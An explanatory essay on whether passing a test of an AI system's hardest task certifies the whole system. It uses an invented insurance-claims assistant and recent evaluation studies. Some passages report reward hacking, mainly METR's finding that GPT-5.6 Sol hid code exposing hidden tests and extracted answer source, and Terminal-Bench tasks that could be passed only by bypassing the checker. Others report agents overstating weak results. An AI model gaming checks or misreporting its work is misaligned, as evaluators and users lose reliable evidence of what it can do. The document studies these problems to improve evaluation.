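# Whether testing a system's hardest task certifies the whole system

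## What a core task, a wrapper and a certificate are

Many AI systems are built to do one difficult task, such as diagnosing a patient from a case description or finding and fixing a fault in code. An AI model does that task, engineers build ordinary software around it, and people use the resulting system. Developers, buyers and regulators often judge such a system by a test of the difficult task alone. For a medical system, the test might count how many diagnoses the model gets right from several hundred case descriptions for which doctors already know the answer. How much that count shows about the whole system depends on what people want to conclude from it.

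### An insurance-claims assistant

In an invented example, an insurer uses an AI assistant to settle medical claims. A hospital submits a claim for a knee MRI. Software fetches the patient's record and insurance policy. A language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply) reads these and the claim, then decides whether the policy covers the scan. If it does, software enters the payment in the insurer's accounts, and a clerk checks a summary on a screen and confirms the payment before any money moves.

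The coverage decision is the *core task*, the difficult task at the centre of the system, on which people think its usefulness or danger depends. The *core component* is the part that performs the core task, here the language model. Everything else is the *wrapper*, including the software that fetches and enters information, the databases behind it, safeguards such as a rule that holds back very large payments, and the clerk. The *system* is the core component and wrapper together, as the insurer runs them on its own claims. Because the setting is part of the definition, the same software at another insurer, with other policies and a more hurried clerk, is a different system.

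The *harness*, which engineers also call a scaffold, is the part of the wrapper that gives the model its inputs, runs its actions and determines when it stops. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, define it as three procedures, h = (C, U, T). C builds the text given to the model at each turn, U carries out the model's chosen action and records the result, and T ends the run. In the claims assistant, C determines whether the model receives ten years of the patient's record or only the last two visits, U retrieves another document when the model requests one, and T closes the case after a fixed time, with or without a decision. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) adds memory, permission rules and the policy for retrying failed steps to the list.

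The word "harness" also has an older use in testing, and *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) separates the two. An evaluation harness runs a model through a set of tasks and marks the results, so it observes the work from outside. An agent harness acts while the work is going on. de Macedo also sets a stricter condition for what counts as a harness, requiring at least one control that works whether or not the model follows its instructions. The looser definition is more useful for evaluation, since even a crude program that only pastes documents together can change what the model gets right.

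A *component test* examines one part on its own, with inputs the tester supplies. For the assistant, a tester might take 1,000 old claims on which senior assessors agree, give the model each claim with the correct record and policy text, and count how often its decision matches theirs. An *end-to-end test* runs the assembled system and scores the final outcome. The tester sends claims through the portal hospitals use and checks whether the right sum reached the right account. If the software sometimes fetches the record of another patient with the same name, only the end-to-end test can catch the error, because the tester supplies the record in the component test.

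*An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction using the example of a parking car. The car is not safe just because its object-recognition model scores well, since it must also manoeuvre precisely and avoid obstacles.

Nobody can test a language model without a harness. Even the tester's script that joins claim, record and policy into one text is a small harness, and it differs from the insurer's. This is why Wang and colleagues treat a score as a property of a model and a harness together.

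### Why evaluators test the core alone

The most obvious reason is cost. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone could download the older language benchmarks and run them on a laptop within a few hours. Some model tests now require much more. The paper reports that one run of HELM, a broad set of benchmarks from Stanford, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones. An end-to-end test of the claims assistant needs a working copy of the insurer's accounts, invented patients and several days of clerks' time, and the tester learns about only one insurer. Even *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026), which argues for testing whole systems, concedes that this costs more and is harder to standardise.

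Evaluators also want results that they can repeat and compare. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of government evaluators called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, says that automatic scoring is attractive because it scales and is consistent across models. It also warns that choosing to automate creates pressure to test whatever a machine can easily score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the demand for comparable results to DARPA, the US defence research agency, which in the late 1980s needed to know whether the researchers it funded were making progress. DARPA set everyone the same concrete problem, published the training data and scored the results on data that nobody had seen. Comparing models this way works only if everything except the model stays the same, but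 real wrappers vary from one customer to the next. A company that sells one model to a hundred insurers could hardly test it inside each insurer's accounting software.

Another reason for testing only the core is a guess that failures will occur there, which such a test cannot check. Programmers have fetched records from databases for decades, whereas a coverage decision depends on vague wording and incomplete notes, so it seems sensible to spend the testing budget on the decision. The guess may well be right for a particular system.

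Some evaluators now doubt that the core can be separated. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) expect isolating the model to become increasingly impractical, because vendors often do not disclose how their products work inside and the parts may be hard to separate. They prefer to evaluate the system as a whole. One drawback they admit is that the ability credited to a model then depends on the harness around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Similarly, a test of historical memory measures searching if a search engine is available. Narrow tests therefore still help to explain why a system fails, but Burnell and colleagues insist that such tests cannot replace end-to-end evaluation of the work a system will do.

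### What it means to certify

To *certify* is to give an outsider grounds to rely on a stated claim, under stated conditions and with a stated error rate. The outsider might be a hospital or regulator that was not present at the test and cannot repeat it.

Formal certification is narrower. The international standard ISO/IEC 17000, as reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, defines attestation as issuing a statement that someone has shown specified requirements are met. According to the standard, the statement conveys assurance but is not in itself a legal guarantee. Gaia-X's *Certification* defines certification as attestation by a third party. For products, the International Accreditation Forum's *What is certification* says the requirements are in contracts, regulations or specifications. In the broader sense, a developer's own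 test can certify something without a third party, if outsiders have good reason to trust the grounds. In both senses, somebody must first write down the claim.

Suppose that the model in the claims assistant matches the assessors on 900 of the 1,000 old claims. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out what it takes to get from such a count to a claim about future cases. The observed 10 per cent is the *empirical error*, the average of the mistakes on the test items. What the insurer cares about is the *expected error*, the average over all the claims from which the items came. In their shorthand, M ∧ A → I: a measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A. Three assumptions are enough for this particular step:

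- The test claims are independent of the model, so that, for example, the developer did not train the model on them.
- They are independent draws from one and the same distribution, which has to be the distribution of the claims that the insurer will face.
- There are enough of them for the empirical error to lie close to the expected error.

If these hold, a standard statistical method puts the model's true success rate between about 88 and 92 per cent, and ranges calculated this way miss the true rate at most about one time in twenty. This gives us the three parts of a certificate. The claim is that the model decides between 88 and 92 per cent of cases as the assessors would. The conditions are this version of the model, this mix of claims, and the correct record and policy text supplied each time. The error rate is how often a certificate issued this way would be wrong, which is at most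 about one time in twenty. It is separate from the model's own rate of mistakes, which is part of the claim.

Much evidence falls short of this but is still useful. An observation raises confidence in a statement whenever it would be more likely if the statement were true than if it were false, and this condition is easy to meet. If a salesman shows the insurer ten claims and the assistant decides all ten correctly, the insurer should think somewhat better of the product. But a model that is wrong on one claim in ten would get all ten right about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰), and the salesman chose the claims. Similarly, a high mark in a medical licensing examination makes competence at coverage decisions more plausible but doesn't measure it.

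A claim can be specific enough to certify and still cover only one part of a system. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI models that predict how their surroundings will change, gives the example of a claim that a model's forecasts of where pedestrians will be are calibrated over three seconds on urban routes kept out of training. This claim covers only the forecasts, and the survey warns against using evidence from one stage to draw a stronger conclusion about the system.

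### Four claims from one test

People draw four different claims from a test of the core task:

- *The system will work.* Hospitals send in claims, and the right payments go out.
- *The system cannot do a given harm.* The harm requires some difficult task, the model failed at that task, and so the harm is out of reach. This is the *rule-out argument*.
- *The system is safe.* The model behaved well when tested, so the assistant will not do serious damage in use, by leaking records, for instance, or refusing urgent treatment.
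- *The system is as hard to break as its core.* Whoever wants to cheat the insurer must first fool the model, and fooling the model is hard.

The same kind of test can serve more than one of these purposes. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites earlier work saying that developers and regulators use capability tests to determine whether a system is safe to deploy, while organisations that adopt AI use them to find out whether a system can automate a task.

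The 900 correct decisions are some evidence that the assistant will work, because they show that one necessary step mostly succeeds when the software supplies the right documents. How strong this evidence is depends on the success rates of the other steps. The score does not show that the assistant is incapable of a given harm, such as helping a dishonest clinic word false insurance claims so that they pass. If anything, it suggests that the assistant could help, since a model that can identify what a policy covers can give better advice on what to write.

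The score shows very little about safety, because it counts the 100 wrong decisions the same way whether they are small overpayments or refusals of cancer treatment. The test also didn't include anyone who asked the assistant for a neighbour's medical record. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, and a count of correct decisions measures only the former. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) draws a similar contrast between checking whether a model's output is correct and checking whether an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) behaved correctly over time. The score also doesn't show how hard the system is to break, since a fraudster who can alter the account number after the coverage decision doesn't need to fool the model.

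Suppose instead that the model did no better than guessing. That would be strong evidence against the claim that the assistant will work. It would also give some support to the claim that the model could not help the dishonest clinic, at least for this model in the tester's harness. It would not support the claim that the assistant is safe, because an assistant with poor judgement and the power to enter payments can do damage by mistake.

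Reynolds (2026) explains in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that it is easy to mistake one conclusion for another because several descriptions fit the same results. "The model decides coverage correctly" and "the model decides coverage correctly when someone has supplied the right record" both fit the results on all 1,000 test claims. Their predictions differ when the software fetches the wrong file, and more test claims of the same kind would not have distinguished them.

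Adding a second study may not help either. The insurer might have good evidence that its clerks catch most wrong decisions, gathered when junior assessors made those decisions. Combining this with the model's score doesn't establish that few wrong payments will go out, because the model may make quite different mistakes from a junior assessor, and nobody has studied whether clerks notice them. Reynolds argues that good grounds for each of two inferences are not necessarily good grounds for a conclusion that depends on both.

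### Three senses of "hard"

Evaluators single out the core task because it is hard, and the word can mean three things.

A task may be *hard for people*. Coverage decisions are hard in this sense if new assessors need long training and still disagree. This is a natural but not very reliable way to pick the core task, because people and machines do not find the same tasks hard. Some tasks are easy for people but hard for AI systems, which is why Burnell and colleagues want tests to include them. The claims assistant might fail on a crooked fax that any clerk can read at a glance.

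A task may be *hard for current models*, which has to be measured and can change over time. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, has fitted statistical models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks, and shows that the method also estimates how difficult each question is. These estimates depend on the models tested and the harness they ran in. The rule-out argument relies on this kind of hardness, so its conclusion can stop holding when a better model or harness arrives.

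A problem may also be *provably hard*. Strictly, this means someone has proved that no method can solve it within stated limits of time and computing power. Such proofs are rare, and cryptographers mostly work with a conditional version. For example, nobody has proved that it is hard to split a very large number into its prime factors, but decades of attempts on ordinary computers have failed. Designers therefore assume that factoring is hard, and prove that anyone who breaks their scheme could also factor such numbers. This kind of proof, called a *reduction*, covers every attacker within its assumptions, including those who use methods not yet invented.

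Testing alone cannot establish hardness in this last sense. If 1,000 forged claims fail to fool the model in the claims assistant, the insurer has learned only how the model handles those forgeries and the methods used to make them. No theorem establishes that coverage decisions are difficult to manipulate, so saying that the assistant is as hard to break as its core gives no mathematical guarantee that it is hard to break.

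## Whether passing the hard task shows that the system will work

Suppose that the insurer buys the claims assistant because its model decided 900 of 1,000 old claims correctly. The insurer expects that a system able to do the difficult part will manage the rest. With human staff this expectation is usually right, since an assessor who can apply a vaguely worded policy to an incomplete medical history can almost certainly copy an account number. For an AI system, the same reasoning needs four premises:

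- *The score reflects doing the task.* The model earned its marks by deciding claims, and not through a fault in the test.
- *Whatever can do the hardest part can do the easier parts.*
- *Abilities shown separately combine.* A model that can summarise a record, decide a claim and word a payment instruction can also do these things in sequence.
- *The test matches the job.* Its inputs resemble those that the system will receive, and its scoring rewards what the insurer needs.

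### Whether the score reflects doing the task

A model can be right for the wrong reason. If some of the old claims still had the insurer's decision letter in the file, the model could score well by reading the letter. It would then do worse on new claims, which have no such letter.

Tests of agents offer more openings of this kind. Each task comes with files, tools, a computing environment and a checker, the program that decides whether the result passes. In the benchmark Terminal-Bench, for example, agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) audits the production records of a new version of the benchmark, which cover 639 scored tasks and 28,801 trials. It concentrates on 125 tasks that no agent had passed honestly, which would look like the hardest to anyone reading the results.

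The records included several control runs. Some submitted the task author's own solution, to see whether the checker accepted it, and some submitted nothing, to see whether the checker rejected it. In others, an agent received instructions to pass by any available route. The auditors combined these runs with logs and review notes and sorted the 125 tasks as follows:

| What the records showed | Tasks |
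|---|---|
| The author's solution passed and no serious fault appeared | 78 |
| The author's own solution failed | 14 |
| Faults in the computing environment caused at least half of the failures | 8 |
| Agents could pass only by getting around the checker | 4 |
| Too little evidence to tell | 21 |

Agents scored zero on two tasks for different reasons. On the first, they failed 33 times although the author's solution worked, and half of the failed attempts produced more than 275,000 tokens (short pieces of text). On the second, a fault in the computing environment ended all 18 attempts before the agent had done any real work.

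The audit is about failures, but faulty checkers matter just as much when a developer later reports a pass. Agents could pass four of the tasks in the table only by bypassing the checker, so a pass on one of those would mean that the agent had found a bypass. The true number may well be higher, because the auditors required saved proof of a bypass and did not count a suspicious pattern of scores alone. They are also cautious about the 78 apparently sound tasks, because the records for 53 of them contain only one run of the author's solution, and one successful run does not show that the checker would accept every valid solution.

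Cheating had a much larger effect on a result that METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published in June for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it hid code in its interim submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that showed the expected answer.

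The result therefore depended on how the testers scored the cheating runs. Counting them as failures, as the group usually does, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The estimate could vary this much because the suite had few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) had described a suite of 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data on several of the most informative tasks.

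A buyer cannot tell from any of these figures how well the model would work. A cheating run delivers no usable result, so it is wrong to count it as a success. But Sol might have completed some of the tasks honestly if it had found no way to cheat, so counting every such run as a failure may understate its ability. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

### Whether skill at the hardest part extends to the easier parts

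People who can solve the hard problems in a subject can usually solve the easy ones, because they learned the easy ones first. Training a neural network does not impose this order. A network can have *jagged competence*, which *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) defines as low average error together with failures on particular inputs.

The source of these failures is hard to study in a large model because nobody knows exactly which smaller skills a hard task requires. Tsiokos therefore built a two-layer game simple enough that every correct answer can be calculated. On each turn, a network sees a board of four records, each placing a weight in one of five slots. The lower task is to add up the weight in each slot. The upper task, predicting the next board, depends on the total in the first slot. A light total turns a hidden switch off, a heavy total turns it on, and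 a middling total leaves it unchanged. If the switch is off, the next board's first slot will be light, middling or heavy with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼. If the switch is on, the probabilities are ¼, ¼ and ½.

Tsiokos trained small networks on the upper task alone. In ordinary play, their predictions were almost perfect, with an average error less than a thirtieth of the limit for passing. But on specially constructed sequences of boards, the worst predictions were off by about 0.25 in probability. The two sets of probabilities differ by the same amount, so a network that had the switch in the wrong position would make an error of this size.

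Tsiokos also trained simple classifiers to read the slot totals from the networks' internal values. The classifiers read the first slot's total correctly 97 to 98 per cent of the time, but the totals of the other four slots only 5 to 10 per cent. The upper task needs only the first slot, and the networks had learned little else of the lower task. Even the first slot was not quite reliable, because networks tended to put a board in the wrong category when its total was close to a cut-off. By analogy, a model could learn to decide coverage without learning to add up the items on a bill, if the decisions in its training never depended on the sum.

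These networks are tiny, and Tsiokos leaves open whether larger systems behave the same way. When a classifier fails to read a total, the network may still hold that information in another form. Patchy knowledge of the lower task is also only part of the explanation, because some failures remained when Tsiokos supplied the exact totals.

A defender of the hard test can reasonably reply that the insurer needs only a reason to expect the model to do the easy things, not proof that it can do every one, and that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Some recent evidence supports this. *Representation Alignment as a Bottleneck in LLM-Based Retrosynthesis Planning* (Yoo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on three chemistry subtasks, using five measures. Apart from ties, the models ranked in the same order on every measure, except that two of the weakest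 swapped places on one. METR reasoned similarly when its own measurement of Sol failed. It concluded from OpenAI's results on other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models.

This reply supports only a rather weak prediction. The five chemistry measures are closely related, and the models ranged from GPT-5.2 to one that scored zero on everything, a spread so wide that almost any two tests would rank them in the same order. Correlation also doesn't show how well a model does on either test. Suppose that five models decide 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent of claims correctly, and can read 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of crooked faxes. The scores are perfectly correlated, but the best model still can't read half of the faxes. The pattern may also not hold for a model that its developer has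 trained mainly on the core task, since such training is less likely to produce the neighbouring skills.

### Whether separate abilities combine

The chemistry study also tested whether a model that can do each step of a task can do the whole task. The task was retrosynthesis, working backwards from a target molecule to simpler substances from which a chemist could make it. The models received molecules in SMILES, a notation for writing a molecule as a line of text. They had to describe the possible reactions in PDDL, a language for planning problems. A conventional planning program then searched this description for a route to the target.

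Yoo and colleagues first tested the steps separately. The models had to match labels to SMILES strings, sort the substances in each reaction into ingredients and products, and write the PDDL description from reactions already sorted this way. GPT-5.2 scored between 93 and 100 per cent on every measure. But when the models had to go directly from SMILES to PDDL, none of the seven, including GPT-5.2, produced a valid route.

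Performance recovered when the researchers divided the work into stages and supplied the correct intermediate results. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 then solved every problem. A real system would have to use its own intermediate results, including any mistakes, so the researchers also tested the models by feeding each stage the model's own output from the previous one. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 still solved every problem, and their routes matched the known ones 98.6 per cent of the time.

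These models' abilities combined only when a harness divided the task and passed the results along. The same scores on the parts were compatible with both complete failure and complete success on the whole task. Yoo and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was translating between different ways of representing the problem. Their comparison does not quite isolate this cause, because in the direct version the models also had to do everything in one step. The inputs differed too, since the first subtask went from labels to SMILES, while the direct task started with SMILES.

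The scores on the parts also did not show which models would work. Gemini 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored within one percentage point of each other on all five measures, but with the same intermediate results, Gemini 3.1 solved every problem and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none.

A model trained on each step of a task separately can do very badly when it has to combine them. Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write down a chess position after a given move. The positions were in FEN, a compact line of letters and digits. The model handles a grid of the board much better, so a sensible method is to convert FEN to a grid, make the move on the grid and convert the result back to FEN. The model gave exactly the right position 91.2 per cent of the time after training on this whole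 chain. When trained on the three steps separately, it succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time if the training examples for the steps used the same positions, and 0.4 per cent if they used different ones.

The models trained on separate steps got 63 to 64 per cent of the board's rows right, which is worse than if they had simply copied out the position before the move. A chess move changes at most two of the eight rows, so copying would have got at least 75 per cent right. In a related experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a model to make moves both in FEN and on the grid. It was right 74 per cent of the time in FEN and 91 per cent on the grid, but only 1.6 per cent when it had to start in FEN, work on the grid and return to FEN. The model had not been trained separately to convert between the two, so it lacked part of the chain, but a tester who saw its high scores might easily have expected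 more.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found a similar pattern with a different training method, which rewards a model for correct final answers. Their tasks were operations on stored data, such as inserting a number into a list or deleting one. Training on single operations often improved performance on those operations but brought little or no improvement on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. Training on sequences improved performance on sequences and largely preserved or improved it on single operations. A small pilot study gave the same result with user requests that required either one call to a software tool or several.

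Examples of separate skills can even make a model worse at combining them. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed 12 open models, most of them now old, how to carry out pairs of simple operations, such as replacing words with their opposites and swapping their order, and then asked for both at once. Adding more examples of the single operations generally lowered accuracy, because the models often performed only one of the two.

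The results on chess, stored data and word operations come from small or old models and narrow skills. The largest current models have trained on many combinations of skills and may well combine them more reliably, so a success rate of 0.3 per cent does not predict how they would perform. The insurer would still have to test the combination to know whether they can do it reliably.

### Whether the test matches the job

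Changing the format of the input can greatly affect a system's performance even if the information stays the same. Kim and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, before any chess training, on predicting the position after a move. It scored 47.4 per cent when they gave it the positions as grids and 3.9 per cent when they gave it the same positions in FEN notation. Similarly, a test on neatly typed medical records may be a poor guide to performance on the records hospitals actually send. A test may also mislead because users leave out details that a tester supplies.

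The scoring can also differ from what the job requires. Some of the best evidence comes from programming. Programmers propose a change to a shared project by submitting a *pull request*, which the project's maintainers either merge or send back. Benchmarks usually judge changes with automatic tests instead. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed such tests on 38 per cent of the problems, give or take 19 percentage points. When the researchers reviewed some of its pull requests by hand, none was fit to merge as it stood.

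In March, METR (2026) published a larger study that used real maintainers as judges. Its problems came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults and requests from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Most of these pull requests had passed the automatic tests. To allow for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them, so METR used that rate as the baseline for scaling the results. A model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted would therefore score 50 per cent.

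Even after this correction, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic test score. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. Some of these were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on more problems than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its changes, because much of the additional passing code was poor.

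METR's finding is that a pass rate of 60 per cent on the benchmark does not mean that a project could use 60 per cent of the model's changes. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt each, whereas human programmers revise their work after comments, and better instructions might have removed many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so more recent models may do better.

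The gap can be wider if the job is open-ended. Most tests of whether agents can do AI research give them a fixed measure to improve, such as the accuracy of a small model, and have a program calculate the improvement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave the central questions of two unpublished papers, one at a time, to an agent using Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as if for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

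The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half the money unspent. Automatic reviewers they consulted along the way pointed out many of the faults, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

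Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had done the work and had their own views on how to answer the question. Peer review is also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But the automatic reviewers raised many of the same objections as the authors. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the experiment on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and found nearly all the same failings. These agents would have deserved a high mark for engineering, but that mark would have misled a laboratory that wanted publishable research.

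### When the argument goes through

The argument is strongest for a system that does little beyond its core task. For example, an insurer might use a model to sort scanned letters into twelve folders each night. The testers could use last month's letters, in the form the model will receive, and make sure that nothing in the files gives away the answer. This is close to an end-to-end test, because the model only has to sort the letters and the insurer needs nothing more than letters in the right folders.

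Choosing between two models for the same system also requires less. Scores can be too high for both models and still rank them correctly, and METR accepts that benchmarks are useful for such comparisons. But a small difference in scores is weak evidence that one model is better, as the two Gemini models in the chemistry study show.

If the model has to take several steps, the test must cover the situations in which it will find itself along the way. He and colleagues prove a limit that makes this precise. They consider a model that is sure to complete a task if it makes no mistake at any step. Its probability of failing is then at most

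C × ε

where ε is the model's error rate in a test of single steps. C measures how well the test covers the situations that arise in whole tasks. To find it, a tester takes each kind of situation, works out how many times it comes up on average in a task when the model has made no earlier mistake, and divides this number by the situation's share of the test. C is the largest of the results.

Suppose the claims assistant's model takes five steps to handle a claim and makes mistakes on 1 per cent of single steps in the test. If the test contains every situation in the same proportions as real claims do, C is 5, and the model fails on at most 5 per cent of claims. But suppose one of the five steps always requires the model to work from a summary it wrote earlier, and only 1 per cent of the test items are like this. The situation occurs once in every claim, so C is at least 1 divided by 0.01,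 or 100. The limit on failures is then 100 per cent, which doesn't rule out any failure rate. A model that got all the items of this kind wrong and everything else right would score 99 per cent on the test and fail on every claim. If the test contains no such items, even a model with a perfect score could fail on every claim.

For the claims assistant, the insurer can rely on the model's test results if the testers have checked for leaked answers and cheating, and tested the easier steps as well as the coverage decision. The test inputs must come from the running software, in the proportions it produces them, and a result must count as correct only if the insurer would accept it. The insurer can then use the success rates of all the system's parts to estimate how often the whole system will work.

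## How the success rates of parts combine

Suppose the insurer has moved to a better model and measured all four steps of the claims assistant. The software fetches the right record and policy for 98 per cent of claims. The model decides 95 per cent correctly. The software enters 97 per cent of payments correctly, and the clerk handles 90 per cent of the payments on the screen correctly, for instance by letting a valid one through. A claim succeeds if the right payment goes out at the first attempt, so all four steps have to go right.

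### Multiplying the rates

The chain rule of probability gives the success rate of the whole:

P(all steps succeed) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Here p₁ is the share of claims on which the first step succeeds. Each later p is the share on which that step succeeds among claims where every earlier step succeeded. For the assistant, 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.90 is about 0.81, so almost one claim in five goes wrong even though each step succeeds at least nine times in ten.

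The rule is exact only if the insurer measures each rate on the inputs that the system supplies. If the 0.95 came from typed records, but the software delivers scans and the model decides only 85 per cent of those correctly, the system succeeds 73 per cent of the time. The same goes for the later steps. The program that enters payments needs testing on instructions the model wrote, because a programmer's own examples will be tidier.

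### When the same claims cause several failures

An insurer may have separate figures for each step, such as a log of fetching errors and an audit of the clerks, but no record of whether the errors affect the same claims. Out of 1,000 claims, the four steps fail on 20, 50, 30 and 100. Multiplying the steps' success rates assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of a failure at another.

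Without that assumption, the figures give only a range. In the worst case, no claim fails at more than one step, so 200 claims go wrong and the system succeeds 80 per cent of the time. In the best case, every claim that the other steps get wrong is among the 100 that the clerk mishandles, so only 100 claims go wrong and the system succeeds 90 per cent of the time. It cannot do better, because a series of steps never succeeds more often than its least reliable step.

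Failures probably overlap somewhat, since one blurred fax can make the software, the model and the clerk all fail. This would put the true rate a little above 81 per cent. The range is narrow here because there are few steps and each rarely fails. With ten steps that each succeed 70 per cent of the time, the success rate of the whole chain could be anywhere from 0 to 70 per cent.

### Which step to improve

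If the insurer buys a model that decides 99 per cent of claims correctly, the system's success rate rises from 81 to 85 per cent, again assuming independence. If it keeps the current model and raises the clerk's step from 90 to 99 per cent, perhaps with a clearer screen, the system reaches 89 per cent. Even a perfect model would give only 86 per cent, the combined success rate of the other three steps, which cannot be measured by testing the model alone.

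Raising the success rate of either step by one percentage point helps the whole system about equally, adding 0.90 points if it's the clerk's step and 0.86 if it's the model's. Improving the clerk's step helps more mainly because it has more room to improve. The calculation leaves out cost, and a new model may well be cheaper than retraining every clerk.

### Checkers and second attempts

So far, the wrapper could only lose claims that the model had decided correctly. It can also rescue claims that the model got wrong. Suppose the insurer adds a program that checks each decision against the policy, catches 80 per cent of the model's errors and makes the model try again. The system accepts the second answer without another check. If the checker never objects to a correct decision, the success rate of the core step becomes

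p + (1 − p) × d × r

where p is the model's success rate on the first attempt, d is the share of errors that the checker catches, and r is the chance that the second attempt succeeds after the first has failed.

If the two attempts are independent, r is 0.95 and the core step's success rate rises to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95, or 0.988. The whole system then succeeds about 85 per cent of the time, almost as often as with the 99 per cent model. If the model repeats its error, r is zero and the core step's success rate stays at 0.95.

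Which of these is closer to the truth depends on why the model went wrong. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second run may avoid a slip made in the first. A second run will probably not help if a page of the record is missing. The insurer can raise r by giving the model more information on the second attempt or by using a different model. Even if r is low, the checker can prevent wrong payments by passing the claims it catches to a person.

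Real checkers also reject some correct decisions, and the second attempt may then replace a right answer with a wrong one. If f is the share of correct decisions rejected, and the attempts are independent, the system gains (1 − p) × d × p from corrected errors and loses p × f × (1 − p) from right answers replaced by wrong ones. The second attempt therefore helps exactly when d is larger than f. A checker that catches 80 per cent of errors and rejects 10 per cent of correct decisions still raises the core step's success rate to about 0.983. A checker that rejects right and wrong decisions equally often adds the expense of second attempts without improving the success rate.

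The system's success rate can therefore be higher or lower than the model's score. With this checker and nearly perfect software and clerks, the assistant would do better than the model alone. The improvement was more extreme in the previous section's chemistry experiment, where some models went from no valid routes to complete success with a harness that divided the task into stages.

### Research tasks with ten or more steps

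Errors have more chances to accumulate in long tasks. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on scientific research, including two sets of 40 tasks that each required a complete small project. One task was to find out whether prompts that work well for large language models also improve smaller ones. The agent had to write the code, run the experiment, analyse the results and deliver a report. A language model then judged from the report, code and output files whether the agent had completed each required step.

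On the harder set, the agent Asta Panda completed 68 per cent of the steps on average but only 3 per cent of the tasks in full, which is one task out of 40. Another agent, Asta CodeScientist, completed 65 per cent of the steps and also finished 3 per cent of the tasks. On the easier set, Panda completed 71 per cent of the steps but finished no tasks, while CodeScientist completed 65 per cent of the steps and finished 5 per cent of the tasks. One or two finished tasks are too few to rank the agents, but the results show that an agent can complete most of the steps on average and still finish very few tasks.

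Bragg and colleagues explain the gap with the chain rule. An agent that succeeds at each step 70 per cent of the time completes a ten-step task about 3 per cent of the time (0.7¹⁰). Most tasks had 10 to 15 steps, and with 15 the completion rate falls to about 0.5 per cent. To finish 90 per cent of ten-step tasks, an agent would need to succeed at about 99 per cent of steps. The calculation assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, but the results support its main point. If the failures had been concentrated in a few tasks, the agents would have finished many of the others.

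The step scores may also have been too high. To check the scoring, Bragg and colleagues included an agent called Faker, which invented a report, code and results without doing any research. Faker received credit for 39 per cent of the steps on the easier set and 25 per cent on the harder one, though it completed no tasks.

A newer system, an agent from Zhejiang University running on a DeepSeek model, did better on the harder set. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a September report by the system's own developers, says it met 416 of the 507 requirements, or 82 per cent, and all the requirements on 4 of the 40 tasks. Tasks had an average of 12.7 requirements, so if failures were independent, we would expect about 8 per cent of tasks, or roughly three, to be complete.

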